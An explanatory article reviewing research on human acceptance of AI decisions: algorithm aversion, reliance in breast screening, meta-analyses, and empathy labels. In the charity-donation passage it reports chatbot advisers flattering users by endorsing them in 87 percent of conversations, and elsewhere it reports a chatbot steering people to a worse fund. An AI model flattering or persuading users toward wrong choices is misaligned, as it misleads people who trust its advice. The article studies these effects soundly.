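# Why people accept or reject correct AI decisions, and what explanations and stories change

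## What it means to accept an AI decision

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now recommend or make decisions in medicine, lending, hiring and the courts. Whether people accept a decision is a separate question from whether it is correct. Researchers in psychology, computer science, law and philosophy study acceptance under several names, including trust, reliance, legitimacy and perceived fairness. Much of this work addresses the practical worry that an accurate system will do less good if doctors overrule its correct diagnoses or applicants dispute its correct refusals. Researchers have proposed remedies including explanations of how the system reached its output, explanations in story form, and reasons that appeal to the values at stake.

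In UK breast screening, two specialists read each mammogram and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. If they disagree (or, at some centers, if either wants a recall), the case goes to arbitration. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, took past mammograms from 50,000 women, replaced the second reader with an AI tool made by Google, and had 22 readers arbitrate in pairs. Records from the following 39 months showed which women had turned out to have cancer. The arbiters overruled the AI tool in 93 cases where it had correctly called for a recall. In 80 of these, doctors had originally found the cancer only later, when symptoms appeared between screenings or at the next screening three years on.

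Refusals during arbitration removed most of the AI tool's advantage. Before arbitration, one human reader plus the AI tool flagged 32.4 percent of the cancers that later surfaced between screenings, against 15.4 percent for two human readers. After arbitration, the figures were 8.8 percent with the AI tool and 5.9 percent without it, and Warren and colleagues concluded that the tool had not led to earlier detection. The study used old mammograms, so it did not affect any patient's care.

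The arbiters had reason to doubt the AI tool. In 36 of the 84 cases where the researchers could check the location, the tool was right to recall but had marked the wrong spot, so the visible grounds for its decision were wrong. The arbiters also overruled 2,307 of the tool's 3,124 false alarms. Overall, when a pair of arbiters rejected a recall by the tool, they were right about 96 percent of the time.

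A trial in live screening found a similar reluctance. Murphy reports in *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling* that, in a group of 54,991 women, a panel of radiologists recalled 14.2 percent of the exams flagged by a radiologist but only 4.6 percent of those flagged by an AI tool. Cancer was much more common among the AI tool's flags, at 22 percent against 3.4 percent for the radiologists' flags. However, the 22 percent can only be a share of the women recalled, and the panel may have recalled those with the most convincing AI flags. The trial is therefore weaker evidence than the British study that the dismissed flags were correct.

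### Accuracy and the forms of acceptance

Accuracy is how often a system's decisions match the right answer, when that answer can be established. For example, doctors can check a mammogram reading by waiting to see whether cancer appears. But there may be no agreed right answer for a parole decision or a prison sentence, so calling one "correct" requires more care.

Acceptance is a person's following, complying with or endorsing a decision. The definition is broad because researchers measure several different things.

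One is reliance, the share of cases in which a person follows the AI's recommendation. The usual experiment, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces to earlier research on human advice, has a "judge" who receives advice from an "advisor" and decides what to do with it. Typically the judge answers once alone and again after the advice. If the answers are categories, researchers count how often the judge switches to the advisor's answer (the switch fraction). If they are numbers, researchers compute the weight of advice:

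weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

Someone who first estimates 40, hears 60 and settles on 50 has given the advice a weight of 0.5.

Complying with a decision without appealing it differs from following advice, because the person receives an outcome rather than a recommendation. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Bakker and Kubin, 2026) uses the term "losers' consent" for whether people who do not get the outcome they wanted still accept it as fair. In its experiment, all 181 participants faced decisions that went against their stated preferences. Those who explored a display of other people's experiences and predicted views on the policy rated the process as more legitimate. Seeing the process as legitimate ought to make appeals rarer, but these ratings do not measure appeals.

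People can also judge whether using AI for a decision is permissible at all, even if the decision will never affect them. *Heartless Rulez! Mechanical objectivity, empathic understanding, and the permissibility of AI* (2025) describes a survey experiment in which 793 Swiss students read about an AI system that decides, without human intervention, whether to convict someone of assault. The students rated permissibility on two five-point scales, which were averaged.

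*Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) cites a common definition of trust as an attitude, specifically the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Psychologists distinguish cognitive trust, which is confidence that a process is competent and reliable, from affective trust, which *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* attributes to emotional bonds and perceived care. A related distinction is between performance trust (does the system work?) and moral trust (is it ethical and sincere?). Some philosophers object that real trust requires good will from the trusted party, so people can only rely on a machine, as they rely on a chair. Everett and colleagues reply that, whether or not this is right, people treat AI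 systems as things they can trust.

These measures can give different results. Aydin and Malle (2024), in *Dissociated Responses to AI*, gave participants two finely balanced legal cases, one about parole and one about an insanity plea, followed by an argument from either a "legal advisor" or an "AI legal advisor." The two advisors shifted opinion by about the same amount. But in the insanity case, participants gave the AI advisor an approval rating of 49 out of 100 and the human 59, and approval did not reliably correlate with how much their opinions changed. In a second study, the human advisor scored slightly higher than the AI on performance trust (3.47 against 3.14) and much higher on moral trust (3.48 against 2.54). Whether people appear to accept AI advice as readily as human advice therefore depends on whether the experimenter measures persuasion or trust.

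### The person who uses the advice and the person it concerns

In the screening study, the arbiters used the AI tool's output and the women were affected by the result. Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, distinguish the decision-maker, whom a system may support, from the decision subject. Sometimes they are the same person, as when a patient consults a chatbot about a symptom. When they are different people, acceptance means something different for each. An arbiter sees hundreds of cases, can learn where the AI tool tends to go wrong, and can overrule it, whereas a woman awaiting her result sees only her own case and may not know that AI was involved.

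Most of the evidence on reliance comes from people who are neither experienced professionals nor decision subjects. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, 20 of which used novices, often crowd workers with no stake in the task. In some fields, there is even less evidence about decision subjects. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026) found no study of how AI-assisted triage, advice or decisions in the UK justice system affected the people whose cases were involved. The evaluations it reviewed covered the experience of the staff who operate the systems.

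In *A cold, technical decision-maker*, Woodruff, Anderson and colleagues (2020) asked 60 workshop participants in Finland, Germany, the UK and the US to imagine being subject to AI decisions in stroke diagnosis, job screening, credit scoring and policing. Participants often cared less about a system's average performance than about the chance that it would be wrong about them. When told that a system was 95 percent accurate, several immediately said that they might be in the other 5 percent.

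### Four possible outcomes

If there is a right answer and the person either accepts or refuses the AI's recommendation, four outcomes are possible. The names below follow the usage Raees and Papangelis describe, and the examples are recalls by the AI tool in the screening study.

| | Person accepts | Person refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is right** | Correct AI reliance: the arbiters recall a woman who has cancer | Under-reliance: the arbiters do not recall a woman who has cancer (93 cases) |
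| **AI is wrong** | Over-reliance: the arbiters recall a healthy woman (817 cases) | Correct self-reliance: the arbiters do not recall a healthy woman (2,307 cases) |

Of the 3,124 false alarms, 817 remain after subtracting those that the arbiters overruled. This number probably overstates how often the AI tool misled anyone, since the arbiters might have recalled some of these women without it. In general, when a person and an AI system agree, an observer cannot tell whether the person followed the advice or had the same idea independently. About half of the experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review therefore use measures that depend on the person's first answer. One of them, relative AI reliance, measures how often people who start out wrong and receive correct advice switch to it. Its counterpart, relative self-reliance, measures how often people who start out right and receive wrong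 advice keep their own answer.

The rates of the two errors depend heavily on the setting. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports that teams answering questions with AI help missed 3.9 percent of their opportunities to be helped, while bad advice misled them in 1.7 percent of the cases where they had started out right. That under-reliance rose to 64.5 percent when one AI system gave good advice but another confirmed the team's wrong answer.

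The table also shows why more acceptance is not always better. If the arbiters had accepted every recall by the AI tool, they would have caught the 93 cancers but also called back 2,307 more healthy women, about 25 for each cancer. The goal is for people to accept correct recommendations and reject wrong ones, which is much harder to achieve than a general rise in trust.

### The argument that accuracy is not enough

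Besold and Uckelman gave an early statement of the view that correctness cannot secure acceptance by itself. They held that a correct algorithm will never be enough for satisfactory dealings between people and AI, and that decision subjects need to understand unwelcome outcomes and also "to accept them on a personal and subjective level." Their case rests mainly on understanding. A fuller version, which brings in emotion and values, goes like this:

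1. A decision does good only if people act on it or comply with it.
2. People judge a decision partly by whether the decider seems to grasp what matters to them.
3. Accuracy does not show that the decider grasps this.
4. So people can refuse a correct decision because it seems emotionally disconnected from them.
5. So an explanation of the decision must speak to values as well as causes.

Steps 1, 2 and 4 are empirical. Step 3 is mostly conceptual, and step 5 is normative because it concerns what an explanation ought to do.

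Advice does good only if people act on it, and the screening study shows what is lost when they do not. This is less obviously true of decisions that take effect by themselves. A bank can turn down a loan without the applicant's agreement. If the applicant's acceptance still matters, it must be for another reason, such as the cost of disputes or the moral claim that people should be treated with respect.

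There is decent evidence that people care whether a decision-maker understands their situation. In *Heartless Rulez!*, students found an AI judge more permissible if it always decided identical cases the same way and if it could empathize with the accused and the victim, with empathy having the larger effect. The scenario was futuristic and the participants were students, so the size of the effect may not carry over to real courts. In Woodruff and colleagues' workshops, one German participant said that even if a computer recommends a new hip, the decision depends on how much the person is suffering. But another participant was content not to know how a system worked if it was right 19 times out of 20, and many saw no need for explanation or human review in simple matters such as a parking fine.

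An accuracy rate does not show whether any one person was understood, because it is an average over many cases. A lender's model could predict defaults very well from a few financial variables without any information about why an applicant fell behind on payments. People might still infer understanding from a model's good record, but this would need to be tested. In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025), participants rated supportive responses as more empathic if they believed a human had written them, which suggests that the source matters a good deal whatever the response says.

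The claim that people refuse correct decisions because they seem emotionally disconnected is the part of the argument that most needs evidence. Algorithm aversion, the rejection of advice from an algorithm that people would accept from a human, is a documented pattern. MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* summarizes an analysis of 163 studies which found that people turn down AI even when it outperforms humans if the task feels personal, which supports the claim. In the mammogram case, the complaints were technical. When Warren and colleagues asked their readers where the AI tool was unreliable, 12 of 21 said that it flagged too many calcifications (small calcium deposits), and 12 mentioned cases with earlier images, which the tool did not analyze. The case supports the claim that people can lose accuracy by refusing AI decisions, but not the claim that emotional distance causes refusal.

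The "must" in step 5 does not follow from the other steps alone. It also depends on the empirical premise that people who refuse a decision because they see it as disconnected would respond to an explanation in terms of values, and on the moral premise that it is right to seek their acceptance in this way. Step 5 also requires an explanation to give both the cause of an output and reasons why the output is right, which are different things. And some of the people Woodruff and colleagues spoke to wanted an explanation for the opposite purpose, to help them appeal a wrong decision.

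## When people turn down accurate AI advice

Someone who ignores good advice from an AI is not necessarily averse to AI. University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (2026) describes research showing that people underuse advice even when it is plentiful and good. A test of algorithm aversion therefore needs a human source to compare with the AI, and a way to tell which is more accurate.

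### The first experiments on algorithm aversion

In 1954, Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies that compared statistical formulas with human forecasters on outcomes such as academic performance and parole violations, and the formulas did better. A later analysis of 136 studies on health and behavior found that the formulas had an average advantage of 10 percent. People often relied on human judgment anyway. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named this pattern in *Algorithm Aversion* and tested one explanation for it, that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after seeing both make mistakes.

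In the first of their five studies, 361 people played the part of a business school admissions officer. They received eight facts about each of several real past applicants, such as test scores and interview quality, and predicted how well the applicant had done, as a percentile among classmates. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same facts. Before the main task, one group saw 15 of the model's predictions alongside the true results. Another group made 15 predictions of their own and then saw the true results, a third group did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid based on the model's predictions or their own for ten more applicants, at a dollar for each prediction within 5 percentiles of the truth.

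Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it. This happened in all four studies that varied what participants saw, including two with a different task, ranking US states by their number of airline passengers. Across the five studies, 741 people saw both the model and a human perform, and 83 percent of them saw the model do better. Those who saw the model do better still tended to choose it less often than people who had never seen it perform, although in one of the four studies the difference could have been due to chance.

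By contrast, seeing human errors did not significantly reduce the share of people who bet on the human, even though people's forecasts contained 15 to 29 percent more error than the model's in the admissions task and 90 to 97 percent more in the airline task. In the first study, people who had watched only the model rated their confidence in it at an average of 2.49 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.04 in the control group. People's confidence in their own forecasts hardly varied between the groups.

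The control group had more confidence in the model than in themselves, so these results do not show a general dislike of machines. The model also performed poorly. In the first study, its forecasts would have earned participants an average of $1.78 out of a possible $10, against $1.38 for their own. Anyone who watched it for 15 rounds saw it miss most of the time, and might reasonably not have noticed that it missed slightly less often than they did. This explanation is weaker for the airline task, where the model's average error was about 4 ranks and the human error about 8, yet people who had seen the model were still less willing to bet on it.

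Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found the opposite pattern, which they called algorithm appreciation, in experiments where people preferred algorithmic to human judgment. By the early 2020s there was good evidence for both patterns, but it was unclear what determined which one occurred.

### Capability and personal treatment

*AI Aversion or Appreciation?* (Qin, Lu and colleagues, 2025), the analysis that MIT Sloan summarizes, pooled 163 studies that compared responses to AI and to humans in the same situation, with more than 80,000 participants. These included the original experiments on both aversion and appreciation. The paper proposes the Capability–Personalization Framework, in which people prefer AI for a decision only if they think it is more capable than humans at the task and see no need for personal treatment. Otherwise, they prefer a human. Lu described the desire for personal treatment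 to MIT Sloan as a psychological need "to be recognized as a unique individual."

To test the framework, coders rated each decision context on how capable AI seems at the task and how much the task calls for a personal approach, according to MIT Sloan. The researchers then sorted the results into four groups and averaged the effect sizes in each. The effect size is Cohen's d, the difference between the average responses to AI and to humans, measured in standard deviations. Positive values favor AI. The figures below come from a version of the analysis that splits the contexts at the median rating.

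| Perceived AI capability | Perceived need for personal treatment | Effect sizes | Average d (95% confidence interval) | Range expected for 80% of new studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | 122 | +0.20 (0.09 to 0.30) | −0.26 to 0.66 |
| High | High | 56 | −0.36 (−0.53 to −0.20) | −0.88 to 0.15 |
| Low | High | 144 | −0.40 (−0.59 to −0.22) | −1.15 to 0.35 |
| Low | Low | 92 | −0.70 (−0.99 to −0.41) | −1.87 to 0.46 |

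On average, people favored AI in only one of the four groups, as the framework predicts, and the preference was small. If responses follow a bell curve, a d of 0.20 means about 58 percent of people responding to AI were more favorable than the average person responding to a human. The signs stayed the same when Qin and colleagues removed eight outliers and when they dropped the lower-quality studies. Every range in the last column includes zero, so a new experiment could still find aversion on an impersonal task at which AI seems to excel.

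Aversion is largest in the last row, where the task is impersonal and AI seems less capable. Doubt about AI's competence is therefore enough to make people prefer a human, even when they see no need for personal treatment. When AI seems capable, a perceived need for personal treatment lowers the average from +0.20 to −0.36, more than half a standard deviation.

A supplementary analysis bears on the claim that people refuse AI decisions because they feel emotionally disconnected from them. Thirteen coders rated how much each context involves emotions, and the researchers repeated the analysis with this rating in place of the need for personal treatment. Where AI seemed capable, the average d was +0.18 for emotional tasks and +0.07 for unemotional ones, and neither differed reliably from zero. Where AI seemed less capable, the figures were −0.50 and −0.53. So whether a task was emotional made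 almost no difference once the analysis accounted for perceived capability. The claim could still be true, because a task can involve strong emotions without the decision-maker seeming cold, and the coders did not rate perceived empathy. But the result suggests that people want attention to their particular case, which is a narrower demand than emotional connection.

MIT Sloan also reports that people were more favorable to AI as a physical robot than as an intangible algorithm, and were more favorable in countries with low unemployment. Aversion was stronger in countries with more education and internet use. People were also more favorable when researchers measured attitudes than when they measured behavior, which is surprising given the investment experiments below.

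The meta-analysis has two important limits. Coders rated capability and personalization, and they may have seen a task differently from the people in the original experiment. The pooled articles all date from 2000 to 2022, so participants had little or no experience of modern chatbots. If people now think AI is more capable, tasks will have moved up the table, and people may have shifted from aversion to appreciation on tasks with no personal element. There is also some sign of publication bias, since published studies reported stronger aversion than unpublished ones for tasks where AI seems less capable and personal treatment seems necessary.

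A second meta-analysis, *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), covers 440 effect sizes from 76,142 people in consumer research. It estimates the average aversion to AI at 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations. It argues that this aversion depends strongly on context, is changing quickly, and is often an artifact of how researchers study it.

### A skin-cancer diagnosis and a stock forecast

Suppose that an AI system identifies skin cancer from photographs more accurately than dermatologists do. The framework concerns what the patient believes, so the system's accuracy influences her only if she knows about it and finds it credible. Even if she does, she may feel that a diagnosis requires an understanding of her unique circumstances. According to MIT Sloan, this is why patients often prefer a human doctor to a more accurate machine in such cases. *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations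 Generated by XAI Algorithms* (Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues, 2021) summarizes earlier experiments in which people resisted medical AI when they thought that it neglected what is distinctive about each patient. The case belongs in the second row of the table, so the framework predicts that many patients would rather not have the machine decide.

The patient may be partly wrong about what the task requires. Whether a mole is malignant does not depend on her wishes, and a system can take her age and medical history as inputs. The choice of treatment depends much more on her circumstances. If the framework is right, patients might accept an AI diagnosis more readily when a doctor separates it from the treatment decision, though the meta-analysis did not test this.

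Gertjan Verdickt and Francesco Stradi studied how 3,600 people in the US responded to predictions for the S&P 500 index from human analysts, an AI system or a combination of the two. According to Scoop's *Do Investors Trust AI For Stock Market Predictions?*, participants were most inclined to believe the human analysts and least inclined to believe the AI system. Calling the system "ChatGPT" did not make them more inclined to believe it. This contrasts with MIT Sloan's example of stock trends as a subject on which people readily turn to AI. Stock forecasts should be an easier case for AI because the future return on a share index is the same for every investor, so nobody needs a personal forecast.

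These participants may have doubted the AI system's capability, which would be consistent with the framework. This is plausible because those who understood AI better were more likely to trust its predictions. But the same explanation could be given for any result that counts against the framework on an impersonal task. The framework therefore makes a testable prediction about a particular decision only if researchers measure perceived capability separately, before they look at whether people accept the advice.

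### What people prefer and what they do

Most of this evidence concerns who people would prefer to make a decision, which is a separate question from how much they change their minds after receiving AI advice. Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes studied both in three investment experiments with more than 1,250 people, described in the Russian news report *Ненавидите нейросети?* (Antipov, 2026). Participants first said whether they would prefer financial advice from a human or from AI, and most chose a human. They then provisionally decided how much to invest, received a recommendation from a randomly assigned human or AI adviser, and could revise the amount. They could win or lose real money.

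In all three experiments, AI advice influenced people about as much as human advice did. In the one that also measured trust, people who trusted AI less were more likely to want a human adviser, but AI advice influenced them no less when they received it. Musso and Kappes suggest that people can dislike the technology for reasons largely unrelated to whether a given recommendation looks useful.

*AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* (Musso, 2023), an earlier poster on two experiments with this design, shows only a mild preference for human advisers. On a scale from 0 (strongly prefer an AI adviser) to 100 (strongly prefer a human), the average answer was 56.78. The average weight of advice was 0.43, so participants typically moved a little less than halfway toward the recommendation, whether it came from an AI or a human. But people with a strong preference did take more advice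 from the kind of adviser they favored.

In the investment experiments, people did not discount AI advice relative to human advice, which is evidence against algorithm aversion in this setting. Because the experiments did not test whether the advice was good, they cannot show whether people accept correct recommendations and reject bad ones.

Landes, Francis and Everett found in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* that participants rated human advisers as more trustworthy but were equally persuaded by humans and AI models in everyday moral dilemmas. Aydin and Malle's participants responded in much the same way to legal cases.

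People can also trust an AI adviser more than a human one without acting measurably differently after its advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants were entered in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the question in a live chat with ChatGPT, some with another participant, and some with nobody. They rated the AI adviser as much more rational and trustworthy than the human one, by more than 0.9 standard deviations on each measure. Yet average planned donations did not differ significantly between the groups, at £25.80 after talking to the AI adviser, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice.

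Effort and flattery partly explain the high ratings. The AI advisers wrote about 525 words per conversation, compared with about 65 for the human advisers. They also endorsed what the person was doing in 87 percent of conversations, compared with 47 percent for the humans. When advisers suggested an amount, the average was about £36 for both kinds. The human advisers were ordinary participants with no expertise in charity, so they were a weak comparison for the AI system. There is also no correct donation against which to check anyone's advice.

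These experiments seem to conflict with Qin and colleagues' finding that AI does better on attitudes than on behavior. This may be because "behavior" covers two different things. Dietvorst and colleagues made people choose between two forecasters, whereas Musso and Kappes assigned an adviser and let people move as far toward the advice as they liked. A slight preference for humans can determine which source people choose while barely affecting how far they move toward advice they have already seen. If this is right, aversion should matter most when people decide whether to consult an AI system at all.

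Bank customers may also behave differently from participants in online experiments. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) worked with a large European savings bank to give customers investment advice produced either by AI alone or by a human and AI together. In HEC Paris' *Adding a human touch makes the AI financial advice more persuasive* (2025), the researchers say the human presence made customers more comfortable with the decision. The study did not compare AI with a human working alone, but it suggests that people who would hesitate over purely automated advice may accept it if a person has been involved.

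### Accepting wrong advice

If people readily follow AI advice that they say they do not want, they may also follow it when it is wrong. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, tested this by having participants choose between two fictional index funds, one strictly better than the other. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of correct choices by more than 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered it by almost 30. The experiment had 3,700 participants, according to the University of Bayreuth's *How AI Influences Financial Decisions* (2026).

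Human advisers with a financial incentive to promote a fund also swayed participants, but significantly less than the chatbot did. The chatbot swayed participants just as much when they learned that a bank provided it and had an interest in their choice. In this setting, people were more willing to accept correct advice from AI than from a human, but the chatbot could also mislead them more easily than a human could.

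Valerio Capraro and colleagues studied only wrong advice. IBM Think reports that they asked people about minor visual details in films, such as the color of a team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, using six questions that the AI model almost always got wrong. Participants could decline to answer. Those working alone were right 27.5 percent of the time, while those with access to the AI model were right 9.2 percent of the time and were about two and a half times as confident.

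Access to the model also nearly stopped people from admitting that they didn't know an answer. In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36 percent of the questions, compared with 6 percent for people who could consult it. In a replication, the figures were 44 and 3 percent. The effect persisted when the advice appeared on the screen without people asking for it. Paying participants for right answers and penalizing wrong ones made them more accurate and less inclined to seek or follow the advice, but they were still much less willing to say "I don't know" than people without AI.

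The questions were obscure and low-stakes, and the researchers chose them because the model would get them wrong. The results therefore cannot be used to estimate how often AI misleads people in ordinary use, where following its advice may be a good policy overall. But they show that people may have little ability to recognize when the advice is wrong, at least on questions they know little about.

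Attitudes to AI may have mattered more in a study with real and synthetic faces than in the investment experiments. Lancaster University's *Why relying on AI may lead to poor decision making* reports that AI guidance in the study seemed more likely to mislead participants who thought well of AI. But Musso and Kappes found that low trust did not reduce the influence of AI advice, so it is unclear whether skepticism generally protects people from being misled.

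### Where refusal of correct advice is well attested

The best evidence that people refuse accurate advice comes from situations where they have seen the algorithm make mistakes and must either hand over the decision completely or keep it. Both conditions seem to matter. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2020), a follow-up by the same researchers, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. Some people in the original research may therefore have refused because they did not want to give up control.

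People are also more likely to refuse advice when the alternative is their own judgment. Participants in the original experiments were more willing to bet on the model against a stranger's forecasts than against their own, though this compares separate studies. Most participants who were equally confident in the model and the human bet on the human. In the study that varied the payment rule, some people earned a bonus for any forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth, a much easier target than 5. They became more confident in themselves and chose the model less often, although their confidence in the model was no lower.

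The arbiters in the British screening study also had their own judgment of each mammogram and doubts about the AI tool. The study did not vary these factors, so it cannot show which of them led to the refusals.

There is good evidence, especially in medicine, that feeling a need for personal treatment leads people to prefer a human even when AI seems capable. The evidence that it makes them disregard advice they have already received is weaker. *Learning to choose between advisors, algorithmic and human, over repeated interactions* also points out that most of the research uses one-off decisions. A doctor or loan officer, however, may use the same system for years and learn when to trust it.

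In many of these experiments, people turned down a more accurate source, but not necessarily a correct decision. The admissions model was more accurate on average than the people it was compared with, but most of its individual predictions were wrong. Researchers can show that someone rejected a correct decision only if they know the right answer in each case, as they did in the screening study.

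## Empathy and the sense of being understood

People may refuse accurate AI systems because they think a machine cannot understand them. Qin and colleagues' meta-analysis did not measure perceived empathy. Researchers have tested this explanation more directly by varying whether the decision-maker seems to have empathy, either by describing an AI system as empathic or by changing who people believe wrote a text.

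### Why a missing mind can make a decision seem impermissible

Psychologists call people's beliefs about the mental capacities of others, including animals and machines, "mind attribution". They distinguish agentic mind, the ability to form intentions, from experiential mind, the ability to sense and feel. In *Heartless Rulez! Mechanical objectivity, empathic understanding, and the permissibility of AI*, Patrick Schenk reviews research in which people attributed less experiential mind to AI than to humans. This matters for empathic understanding, the capacity to share another person's feelings and motives, because a system that feels nothing can at best imitate sharing a feeling.

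Two main arguments lead from this belief to the conclusion that an AI system's decision should not stand. The first is that feeling is part of moral judgment. If people recognize wrongs partly through compassion and anger, a judge that can feel neither lacks something judging requires. Schenk connects this view with the political theorist Joan Tronto, who grounds morality in the practice of caring for people rather than in abstract principles. The second is that empathy provides information. In an assault case, the motives of the accused and the feelings of the victim are evidence, and a judge that cannot grasp them may apply a rule without noticing what makes the case unusual.

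If empathy only supplies information, a system that reaches the right verdict without it is no worse for lacking it in that case, and someone who knew this would have less reason to object. But if feeling is part of judging, that person could still object to its absence even when the verdict is right.

The research that Schenk reviews offers some support for both. In one of these studies, from 2018, Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray found that people considered parole decisions less permissible when AI made them than when humans did, because AI seemed to lack a mind. Its perceived inability to feel explained most of the difference. In research on hiring, people objected to algorithms because they thought algorithms could not identify what was unique about an applicant. But Bigman and Gray measured people's beliefs about the AI's mind and did not manipulate them. People who already dislike the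 idea of an AI judge may be more willing to call it mindless, so the belief could partly result from the disapproval.

### The case for an impersonal judge

The rival ideal is mechanical objectivity, under which a process is fair if it applies the same rules to everyone and leaves no room for personal judgment. Scientific photography and standardized accounting are examples. Schenk draws on the historians of science Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison, who wrote in 1992 that machines achieve automatically what human observers could manage only through "iron self-discipline." On this view, lacking feelings is a merit, because a judge who cannot sympathize with anyone cannot favor a defendant for being likable.

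Schenk illustrates the conflict with a driver who gets a parking ticket for being three minutes late after helping a friend find her keys. Under mechanical objectivity, the ticket stands, since anyone else who was three minutes late would have gotten one. Empathic understanding requires someone to hear why the driver was late.

A program that predicts reoffending can give the same score for the same inputs every time and still be wrong or discriminate against Black defendants. Consistency rules out only one kind of error, which is giving different verdicts on identical facts, since they cannot both be right. People who accept an AI decision because machines are impersonal may therefore be accepting a mistake that the machine repeats.

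Some evidence suggests that impersonality appeals to people who receive bad news. *Teacher or Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, Fan and Qi, 2026) cites six experiments with 2,794 participants, who rated unfavorable decisions as fairer when they came from AI than from a human. The proposed explanation is that people see AI as free of emotion and therefore more impartial.

### An AI judge with and without empathy

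Schenk tested both ideals with four versions of the AI judge in the assault case. The versions differed in whether the judge always reached the same decision when the course of events was the same, and in whether it could empathize with the accused and the victim in a way that influenced its decision. Most of the 793 students rated all four versions in random order, although some of those surveyed in 2022 did not. The students gave 3,007 ratings in total.

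Empathy raised permissibility ratings by 0.45 points on the five-point scale, and consistency raised them by 0.26. Both effects were statistically reliable, as was the difference between them. On average, the students preferred a judge with either feature to one without it, so they did not treat the two ideals as alternatives. But these features and the students' background characteristics explained only 6 percent of the variation in the ratings, so most of the disagreement about AI judges came from other sources.

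Some of it came from differences in what Schenk calls social orientation, or how much people value connections with others and want to help society. Students with a stronger social orientation found the AI judge less permissible and cared more about its empathy. The effect of empathy was nearly twice as large for students one standard deviation above average as for those one below. Among students with a weak social orientation, empathy and consistency mattered about equally.

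Schenk's figures imply that each additional point of social orientation lowered the AI judge's permissibility rating by about 0.36 points if the judge lacked empathy, but by only about 0.10 if it had empathy. The missing empathy seems to account for most of socially oriented students' objection to the AI judge. Students keen on technology were slightly more favorable to the AI judge in general, but they were no more impressed by its consistency.

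The Swiss setting, like the reliance on students, limits how far these results apply. The Swiss trust their courts more than people in most wealthy countries do. The data come from 2021 to 2023, and only 37 percent of the Swiss population had used AI systems in 2023. Schenk suggests that empathy might matter less to people with more experience with AI.

A more basic limit is that Schenk told students the AI judge could empathize, which no existing system can do in the required sense, but showed them nothing it said. The result shows that people would think better of an AI judge if they believed it had empathy, but not that a sympathetic tone would make them believe it. Schenk also described the judge as both feeling empathy and letting it influence the verdict, so students may have approved because the judge felt something or because it took motives into account.

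The experiment also did not include a human judge, so it cannot show how much empathy would narrow the gap between human and AI judges. The students judged whether a court may use such a system, but they did not learn whether it convicted the right people. Someone could disapprove of the system and still accept a particular verdict as correct.

### Identical advice under different labels

Researchers can also study empathy by keeping a text the same and changing its supposed author. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) showed 1,050 people four exchanges, each with a patient's question about a medical matter, such as quitting smoking or having a colonoscopy, and the reply. One group read that a physician had written the replies, a second that an AI system had, and a third that a physician and AI had worked together.

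Participants rated the AI-labeled advice as less empathic than the physician-labeled advice, by 0.27 standard deviations, and less reliable, by 0.28, but equally easy to understand. The label affected judgments of competence as much as judgments of warmth.

A second study with 1,230 people, representative of the UK population by age, gender and ethnicity, produced the same pattern. Participants were also less willing to follow the advice if they believed AI had been involved, by at least 0.31 standard deviations. The label lowered both perceived empathy and perceived reliability, so Reis and colleagues cannot say which of the two made people less willing. When participants could save a link to the service, 18.5 percent did so in the AI group and 19.3 percent in the physician group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. As in the investment experiments, people's stated reluctance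 was not reflected in their behavior, although saving a link is a much smaller commitment than following medical advice.

More recent experiments confirm that the label matters but suggest that the wording can matter more. Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, used 65 patient questions from an online forum, each with one reply from a physician and one from ChatGPT. Each participant read one question and one reply, and was told, correctly or incorrectly, who had written the reply. The table shows the average empathy ratings on a five-point scale.

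| | Participants believed a physician wrote it | Participants believed a chatbot wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| **ChatGPT wrote it** | 3.65 | 3.30 |
| **A physician wrote it** | 2.58 | 2.33 |

On average, replies written by ChatGPT were rated about 1.0 point higher for empathy than replies written by physicians, and believing that a physician wrote a reply raised its rating by about 0.3 points. Ratings of trust and quality followed the same pattern. Coders who did not know who wrote each reply found more reassurance and recognition of the patient's feelings in ChatGPT's replies, and found that the physicians' replies seemed much more rushed. The physicians were answering strangers on a public forum, so their replies are weak evidence of how they treat their own patients.

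The estimated effect of the label is also less reliable than the design suggests. Ruben and colleagues kept only 1,454 of 2,484 recruits after excluding those who failed checks such as recalling the stated author. The groups who believed they were reading a chatbot's reply ended up about half as large as the others. If people who doubted the chatbot label were more likely to be excluded, the remaining groups may not be comparable.

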